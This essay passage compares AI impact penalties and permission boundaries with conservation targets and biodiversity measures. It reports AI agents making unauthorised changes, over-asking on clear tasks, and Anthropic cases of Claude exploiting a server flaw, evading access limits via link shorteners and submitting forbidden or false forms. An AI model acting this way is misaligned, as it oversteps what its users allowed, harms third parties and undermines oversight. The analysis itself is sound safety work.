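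Safety tests for AI agents have a similar problem. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks with differing methods and scores. They then ran 12 models on four of them and checked whether the four ranked the models in the same order. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), which is consistent with chance. This suggests that a developer could look safe by choosing which benchmark results to publish. The four benchmarks covered harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in data, and agents that break rules to reach a goal. None was chosen to test accidental damage, so the study doesn't show whether tests of side effects agree with one another.

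### An AI system with different conservation targets

When a government pursues a poor target, politics and money also affect what it does, so the target's effect is hard to isolate. That effect is easier to isolate in an AI system trained on a single objective. In 2022 Daniele Silvestro and colleagues published CAPTAIN, a system that uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, to choose which areas to protect on a limited budget. It learned in simulated landscapes where species spread and died out under pressure from human activity and a changing climate.

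The researchers compared policies trained on different rewards: one for preventing the loss of species, one for preventing the loss of their economic value, and one for protecting as much area as possible. The economic-value policy saved more of the valuable species but let more species die out overall. The area policy protected more land but lost more biodiversity.

CAPTAIN faced no pressure from voters or landowners, yet the area reward still led it to make the kind of choice that Barnes and colleagues criticise governments for. The simulation could also record every extinction, which no real agency can do. With a fixed budget, some conflict between objectives is almost inevitable, so the experiment is more useful as an illustration than as a test of how often real targets fail. It also suggests that a better optimiser wouldn't help an agency that had chosen the wrong target.

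### Checking permission instead of impact

Evaluators of AI agents that work with software now often avoid measuring impact at all. They check whether the agent stayed within its authorisation boundary, the set of changes a user has permitted it to make. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark called SABench that does this for 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list, A, of permitted changes. If W is the set of changes the agent actually made, its unauthorised side effects are

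W \ A

which means everything in W that is not in A. The benchmark's only automatic allowance is for marking an email as read when the agent also does something else with it, such as replying. A program does the checking, with no human or AI judge.

Unlike an impact penalty, this test needs no β, and one change can't make up for another. In one task, a user asks the agent to reply to a client's urgent complaint about a software fault. Four of the 11 models tested completed the task but also commented on a linked support ticket, which nobody had asked them to do.

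Each model attempted each task once, making 2,211 runs. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The 12.8% is easy to misread because its denominator includes every run on 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks. These runs all count as successes because the tasks have no goal that an agent can fail to meet. In one, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The agent should ask which one the user means, so any change it makes before asking is a violation.

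The ambiguous tasks account for 192 of the 252 runs behind the 12.8%. When the instructions were clear, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. That is a better estimate of how often the models did what they were asked and then something extra. The models more often guessed when their instructions told them to ask, which happened in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks.

The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Most of the models now have successors, so the ranking matters less than the finding that models with similar success rates could differ so much in how often they made unauthorised changes.

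People don't always agree on where the boundary lies. Three volunteers judged whether 106 possible changes were authorised, without seeing the benchmark's answers. They reached a clear majority on 78, and the majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. In the other six, the majority would have allowed something the benchmark forbade. There was no clear majority on the remaining 28, which suggests that a program can apply a boundary consistently even where people can't agree on where it should be.

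### When staying inside the boundary becomes the target

The number of violations can become a target too. When the researchers counted only unauthorised changes that people outside the workspace could see, the overall violation rate fell from 15.2% to 7.6%, though the agents had done the same things. A company judged by its violation rate could therefore lower it by writing broader permissions, much as a government can meet an area target by protecting land nobody wants.

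An agent could also avoid every violation by always asking and never acting, so SABench records how often an agent asks an unnecessary question instead of doing a clearly specified task. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the fewest violations, did this most often, on 17.3% of the clear tasks.

In a separate test on 115 tasks, the researchers told three models to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named. The instruction cut the rate of unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but also lowered task success by 13 to 17 percentage points. GPT-5.4's violation rate fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, and its success rate from 95.7% to 79.1%.

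That average probably understates the effect on ordinary work. If the 45 ambiguous tasks in this test counted as automatic successes, as in the main results, the whole drop came from the other 70. GPT-5.4 would then have completed about 65 of those before the change and 46 after it. But the benchmark doesn't simulate the user's reply, and some of these failures would only have been delays if a user had been there to answer.

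### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that its model Claude should not have taken. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

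An impact penalty might have missed some of these actions for that reason. Fetching a page through a shortened link changes almost nothing outside the agent, and reading restricted data may leave the data unchanged. These actions were wrong because the agent got around a limit someone had set. A permission check can detect that even if nothing is damaged.

The boundary itself can be unclear, however. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled out a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Its instructions, read literally, might have allowed this, since filling out a form is a task someone could perform on a web page. In another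 case Anderson describes, the model was supposed to stop before submitting forms on a government website but submitted them anyway. A clearer boundary might have prevented the false tip, but in the other case the model crossed a boundary that already existed.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. An agent can't misread this kind of limit the way it can misread a written instruction, but the limit also blocks harmless uses of the web.

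### What developers' rules ask for

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organisations that test its models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to state in every prompt what is in and out of scope, including the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. It also asks them to phrase each limit as an instruction, telling the model that it should not access the internet rather than that it has no access.

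This distinction matters because a statement about access can be false. In some earlier tests, Claude was told it had no internet access when it did, and Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to doubt that the systems it found were real. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if a connection exists.

These rules are for testers, and they leave people to draw the boundary. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, addresses the model directly. Its September 2025 version asks an agent to work within an agreed scope, which can include the side effects the user will accept, and to limit side effects and tell the user about them. The agent therefore still has to judge which permitted way of doing a task would cause the least damage.

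### Harm inside the boundary and help outside it

A boundary has advantages over an impact penalty. An evaluator can compare each change with a list, without forecasting what would have happened otherwise or deciding how many comments on a ticket are as bad as one deleted file. A large reward can outweigh a penalty but not a firm prohibition. If the list names particular objects and actions, an agent also has little room to reinterpret it. In tests by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code stopped overstepping entirely when they added a paragraph of permissions.

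But SABench says it measures whether an agent complied with its permissions, not how much damage it did. It notes whether outsiders could see an unauthorised change, but it counts a harmless stray reply and a disastrous one equally. If an action stays within the boundary, SABench records no violation, however much harm the action does. If the farmer authorises the West route, the robot can destroy the last orchids without a violation. Similarly, if a user tells a coding agent to delete everything in a folder, the agent is authorised to delete the only copy of the passwords stored there.

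Nature reserves can fail in a similar way, although their boundaries work in the opposite direction, restricting people more inside than outside. The large blue butterfly died out on several British reserves without anyone having to break the rules. An inspector could have checked that a fence was intact without noticing that the grass had grown too tall.

A boundary can also forbid helpful actions. If the farmer has authorised only a trench, the robot is not allowed to clear the brambles that are shading the orchid. An impact penalty would only discourage clearing them, but the boundary forbids it until someone changes the permission. This matters little when the farmer is nearby and can say yes, but it could matter a lot if the robot finds a fire in the hay and has no permission to put it out. The farmer could authorise emergency action in advance, but would then have to define an emergency,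 and a broad exception would give the robot room to reinterpret the rule.

A designer can use both a boundary and a deviation measure. If the farmer permits any of the four routes and nothing else, the robot may not sow weeds to restore the species count, lock the gate against the mower or dig up the orchids and store their seeds. That removes several ways it could have exploited an impact penalty. But the boundary permits all four routes, so it gives the robot no reason to prefer one. The robot still needs a deviation measure to choose between the grasses, the clover, the bumblebee and the orchid.

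## Whether loss can be measured without deciding what matters

If scientists could show which deviation measure was correct, the designer wouldn't have to decide whether an orchid matters more than a crop's pollinator. Philosophers have asked whether science can settle the same kind of choice in conservation. Textbooks usually define biodiversity as variation at every level of life, from genes to ecosystems, which is more than anyone can protect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservation Biology* (2016) describes three proposals for narrowing it down, which differ on whether biologists or the public should decide what to include.

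### Biodiversity as something to discover

Maclaurin and Sterelny (2008), in *What Is Biodiversity?*, look to biology for the answer. They conclude that there are many biodiversities but give species richness a central place. Members of a species breed with one another, so differences between them tend to blend away over the generations. Differences between species last longer because separate species don't mix their genes in this way. A list of species therefore records variety that is likely to survive and that evolution can build on. Where the list leaves out something important, such as how much the species differ in body form, biologists can measure that too.

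Sarkar (2014), in *Biodiversity and Systematic Conservation Planning for the Twenty-first Century*, objects to relying on species richness, using an example from central Texas. One site has two closely related insects, which biologists firmly separated into two species only in the 1970s. Another has a beetle and a small crustacean that are distant relatives, endangered and found only in that region. Both sites have a richness of two, despite these differences. Burch-Brown and Archer (2017), in *In defence of biodiversity*, add that variation within a species matters too. If a warmer climate shifts the flowering season, a plant species whose members flower at different times is more likely to have some in bloom when its pollinators are active.

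Maclaurin and Sterelny could accept these corrections and measure more things. But while biologists can find out which differences last and what those differences cause, they can't show that people should care more about lasting differences than about beautiful ones. Maclaurin and Sterelny rely on option value for that step, so their account is most useful to someone who already wants to keep future options open.

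### Biodiversity as something to choose

Sarkar once proposed that biodiversity is whatever conservation biologists conserve. Burch-Brown and Archer reply that this can't explain why anyone should conserve it. A related definition equated biodiversity with whatever the procedures for choosing protected areas optimise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a procedure could never be wrong about biodiversity, unlike a thermometer, which can be wrong about the temperature.

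In Sarkar's later account, the people with a stake in a place decide together what counts as its biodiversity. They must choose living things, capture the variation among them and cover a range of taxonomic groups. American law focuses on species at risk of extinction in the United States, The Nature Conservancy on types of habitat, and some traditional cultures on sacred groves and everything in them. The account also explains why Americans could reasonably spend a lot on saving the bald eagle even though it was common in Canada.

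This version largely meets the objections, because stakeholders have to give reasons and can make mistakes. But Sarkar also says biodiversity is generally not a global good for outsiders to decide about. If the people in the farmer's district choose a varied set of grasses, clovers and insects but leave out the orchid, the robot could take the West route without causing any loss of biodiversity as the district defines it. Sarkar has a serious reason to favour local choice, because outsiders have created reserves by driving residents off their land. Still, if a species lives in only one district, a local decision can remove it for everyone.

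### Dropping the word

The philosopher Carlos Santana argued in 2014 that conservationists should drop the concept of biodiversity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his argument, different kinds of diversity are only loosely correlated. In South Africa's Cape region, for example, the west has more species but the east has more evolutionary diversity. Diversity also doesn't match what people value. They may treasure a wild place with few species, and many would be glad to see the Ebola virus go extinct. Santana proposed that conservationists instead name the values they share, choose indicators to fit them, and use economics and political science to deal with conflicts.

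Burch-Brown and Archer agree that nature is valuable for more than its diversity, but they think diversity is part of its value, much as self-respect is part of a good life. They also think the word "diversity" can be useful even if the kinds of diversity don't rise and fall together, just as "fragile" describes both brittle paper and glass, which break in different ways. Santana argued that people who really valued diversity would try to maximise it, for instance by engineering new species. Burch-Brown and Archer answer that people value friendship without trying to have as many friends as possible.

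That answer is convincing for people but helps much less with an AI agent. A conservationist can value diversity and still see that filling a lake with engineered fish would be absurd, whereas an agent rewarded for diversity will pursue more of it unless the designer adds a limit. Santana's test may therefore be too strict for a human value but about right for a number that an agent optimises. This is an inference, since neither side was writing about AI.

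Sarkar's more practical objection to Santana is that conservationists would have to rebuild their whole discipline to get rid of an ambiguous word. AI designers have less to rebuild, so they could stop talking about "impact" and name the things they want to protect, but then they would be writing the list that an impact penalty was supposed to replace.

### Preferences inside the numbers

Even a plain count of species usually reflects unstated preferences. Nobles (2025) argues in *The ethical foundations of biodiversity metrics* that if the number of species were all that mattered, nobody should object to raising it with introduced or genetically modified species. Many environmentalists would object strongly. Drawing on earlier work by Newman and colleagues, Nobles says that besides valuing diversity, conservationists tend to favour native species over introduced ones, wild populations over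 domesticated ones, and ecological wholes over individual animals that can feel.

The count of eight species in the meadow reflects one of these preferences, because it leaves out the farmer's cattle. Measures of how well an ecosystem works also reflect preferences. Nobles points out that people tend to welcome fast plant growth in a forest but not in an algal bloom.

Recognising many values doesn't necessarily help. Nobles warns that if an international framework accepts a wide range of values and measures without ranking them, governments can pick whichever method supports what they already wanted to do. Similarly, if West were slightly cheaper, a pipe company could choose species richness as its measure, since West ties for best on that measure.

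A more basic objection to preferring wholes over individuals is that a species can't feel pain or want to go on living, so some philosophers think only its members can be harmed. Burch-Brown and Archer cite Rawles, who argues that we should object to destroying ecosystems mainly out of respect for the lives of individual animals, regardless of how they differ from one another. Nobles cites a review by Wienhues and others, which found that most arguments against extinction rest on something other than the species itself, such as the well-being of individuals or people's ties to a landscape.

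The two views can lead to opposite actions. Suppose a trench must pass through the burrows of either 200 common voles or the last six voles of a rare species. A robot penalized for each extinction kills the 200, while one penalized for each death kills the six. In the meadow, the West route directly destroys only a plant. If only creatures that can feel count, West is one of the least harmful routes, and East may be the worst, depending on whether bumblebees can suffer.

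Many people will find that hard to accept about the orchid. Nobles has the same worry that an approach centred on feeling creatures could let other species die out as long as the ecosystem still supported the ones that feel. Someone could also hold that deaths and extinctions are separate losses, but would then have to decide how many common voles are worth one rare species. Fieldwork can't settle that, though it can show how many voles live in each burrow.

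### Impact on anyone with goals

Some AI researchers have hoped to avoid such choices by measuring a kind of impact that matters to everyone. Turner, who led the work on attainable utility preservation, illustrates this with imaginary robots on another planet that care only about collections of pebbles. If all their pebbles turned into worthless blocks, the robots would lose everything they valued, but humans would hardly care. Turner calls this value impact, because it depends on having particular values. An asteroid hitting the planet would be an objective impact, because it would matter to almost anyone living there, whatever their goals, since they couldn't pursue those goals if they were dead.

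Many events have both kinds of impact. A promotion gives someone money, which is useful for many goals, and perhaps also a job that only they wanted.

A measure of objective impact could be very useful against the disasters that worry safety researchers most. An AI that took control of the world's farms and power stations would interfere with nearly every human goal. But hardly any goal requires an orchid species to exist, so its extinction is almost entirely a value impact, and a list of random goals protects it only weakly. The same is true of much of what conservationists try to save.

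A neutral measure can also rank ordinary pollution badly. In Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example, the baseline is an idle plant, and the agent loses points for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent can use either of two reactions that each earn 100 points, while shutting down the plant earns nothing.

| Penalty per tonne (β) | Score with 1 tonne of poison | Score with 20 tonnes of oxygen | What the agent does |
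|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 80 | releases poison |
| 4 | 96 | 20 | releases poison |
| 6 | 94 | −20 | releases poison |
| 101 | −1 | −1,920 | shuts the plant |

No positive β makes the agent choose oxygen. The penalty makes things worse by giving the agent its only reason to prefer the poison.

The designer could count only toxic waste, but would then have to decide which organisms it must be toxic to. Oxygen kills many microbes that live without it. A chemist can measure the dose of a substance that kills half the fish in a tank, but someone has to decide that fish matter. Lindner and colleagues note that attainable utility preservation can include such values in its list of goals, such as keeping fish alive in the river. But a list meant to work in every situation is as easy to get wrong as the original reward.

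### Hubinger's doubts

Turner has suggested that an impact measure might stop a powerful agent with a flawed objective from ruining things. Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub, is sceptical. An AI may go wrong because its training objective leaves out something people want, or because it comes out of training with a goal that differs from the objective. Adding an impact penalty to the objective does little about the second problem, because the AI isn't pursuing that objective. A penalty could help with the first, but to solve it completely the penalty would have to cover basically everything people care about, and Hubinger doesn't see what it would add at that point.

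This argument is persuasive if the penalty is supposed to make a powerful AI safe by itself. But Lindner and colleagues treat it only as a coarse approximation. An office robot that avoids most vases is better than one that avoids none, even if its penalty would fail to protect an orchid.

Hubinger finds the mathematics more promising for checking whether an AI's method of pursuing goals favours some goals over others. The evaluator applies the method to each goal and records how much better it does than doing nothing. The score is the standard deviation of those gains, so zero means the method helps every goal equally. Here is an invented comparison of two methods.

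| Method | Gain for hay | Gain for the crop | Gain for orchids | Average gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.3 |

An average can't distinguish the two methods, but the standard deviation shows that B is much better at producing hay than at saving orchids. Hubinger worries that if AI systems serve some human values better than others, those values will gradually prevail over the others. But the evaluator still needs a list of goals, and Hubinger leaves removing the need for a complete list to future work. A commenter on the post adds that if the list includes something impossible, such as building perpetual motion machines, even an even-handed method will look biased.

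### Pandas, earwigs and people

Some people hope that a powerful AI would look after humans for much the same reason humans protect wildlife. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mainly expect an AI to end up with strange desires that don't include a drive to preserve, but they also argue that even a humanlike drive to preserve would not be enough.

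Yudkowsky and Soares start from the claim that people preserve nature selectively. People rally to protect pandas but pay little attention to the giant earwig, and they might gladly wipe out mosquitoes that carry malaria. With better technology, people might also edit what they kept. Screwworm flies, for example, lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae cause great pain as they eat. Many people would rather alter the flies than preserve them exactly as they are. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that an AI's drive to preserve would also be mixed up with its other values, so it might keep humans but remove their loneliness or their music.

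The claim about people is largely right, and Nobles also cites evidence that attractive species get a disproportionate share of conservation money. But a written rule can be less selective than the people who wrote it. The Endangered Species Act protected the snail darter regardless of the fish's appeal, until Congress exempted the Tellico Dam. The claim about editing parasites is more speculative, but the argument only requires that some people would want to do it.

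The argument's weakest step is the inference from human drives to the AI's. Human concern for nature developed alongside hunger, disgust and a fondness for furry animals, so it isn't surprising that these drives affect one another. A designer could write a penalty that treated pandas and earwigs alike. The penalty could also count any editing of humans as a change, so it would discourage removing people's music. A selective drive in humans therefore doesn't show that one specified for an AI must be selective.

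But writing the penalty doesn't ensure that an AI will care about it. If training can produce a goal that differs from the objective, as Hubinger fears, the drive the AI acquires may be as jumbled as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. The evidence for that has to come from how AI systems learn, and facts about pandas add little. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument works well against people who assume that an AI would resemble a kindly conservationist, but it is much weaker against a penalty that an AI has reliably learned.

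Even if a penalty worked as written, its designer would still have to choose what it measures. A count of species gives equal weight to an earwig and a panda, and none to the pain of a screwworm's host. A penalty on every change to humanity would discourage the AI from curing diseases. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI would probably have to care about people's flourishing in particular, and a drive to preserve things as they are is a poor substitute for that.

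### Whose values a measure should follow

If someone has to decide what matters, one answer is that the decision should follow the values of the people affected. *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* (Ohnesorge, 2025) describes this view as a growing consensus among philosophers of measurement and argues against it. Alexandrova, who supports the view, points to Britain's statistics office, which asked the public what mattered to them before choosing measures of well-being. She and her colleague Mark Fabian have also let clients of a British charity help define well-being and choose the questions.

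Supporters disagree about whom to include. Some give priority to the people who use a measure or are described by it. Schroeder prefers the values of the wider public, partly because people may stop trusting science if researchers adapt their measures to particular groups. In the meadow, the first approach would probably favour the farmer's crop, while Schroeder's would give a say about the orchid to people who have never been there.

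Ohnesorge objects that a good quantitative scale is very hard to build, and that building one may require scientists to ignore what stakeholders want. On such a scale, equal differences must mean the same thing, as they do with degrees of temperature. Supporters assume that scientists can achieve this in several ways and let stakeholders choose among them. Ohnesorge finds no evidence for that assumption and offers the history of earthquake measurement as evidence against it.

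Early seismologists ranked earthquakes by their effects at each place. The Rossi–Forel scale had ten levels, based on signs that ranged from instrument readings to general panic. Citizens sent in reports, and maps based on these reports showed where it was dangerous to build. But nobody could show that the step from level 3 to level 5 was as large as the step from 7 to 9, and different signs could put the same earthquake at different levels in one place.

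In 1935 Charles Richter published a scale based on the height of the waves that an instrument records:

M = log₁₀(A / A₀)

Here A is the height of the largest recorded wave, and A₀ is the height of the wave that a standard shock would produce at the same distance. If A is 1,000 times A₀, M is 3. Keiiti Aki later devised a scale based on the movement of the fault, which gives consistent results across regions and instruments. Each earthquake now had one number, but that number was of little use for mapping which streets were at risk, so seismologists in this century have had to revive the older kind of scale.

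Ohnesorge concludes that measures should still serve stakeholders in the long run, but that scientists need freedom to depart from stakeholders' values while building them. This single case doesn't show that measuring biodiversity or impact would work like measuring earthquakes. The revival of the older scale also suggests a compromise, with one measure for studying earthquakes and another for protecting people. An impact penalty seems closer to the second, because it is meant to prevent losses that matter to someone.

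His standard for a good scale is still a useful warning to AI designers. An impact penalty subtracts units of damage from units of reward, so a unit of damage has to be equally bad wherever it occurs. Nobody has shown this for any of the deviation measures, and asking stakeholders wouldn't establish it. For the four routes through the meadow, a ranking would be enough, because they all earn the same reward. If West earned more, the designer would also need to know how much extra reward could justify losing the orchid, and a ranking doesn't include that.
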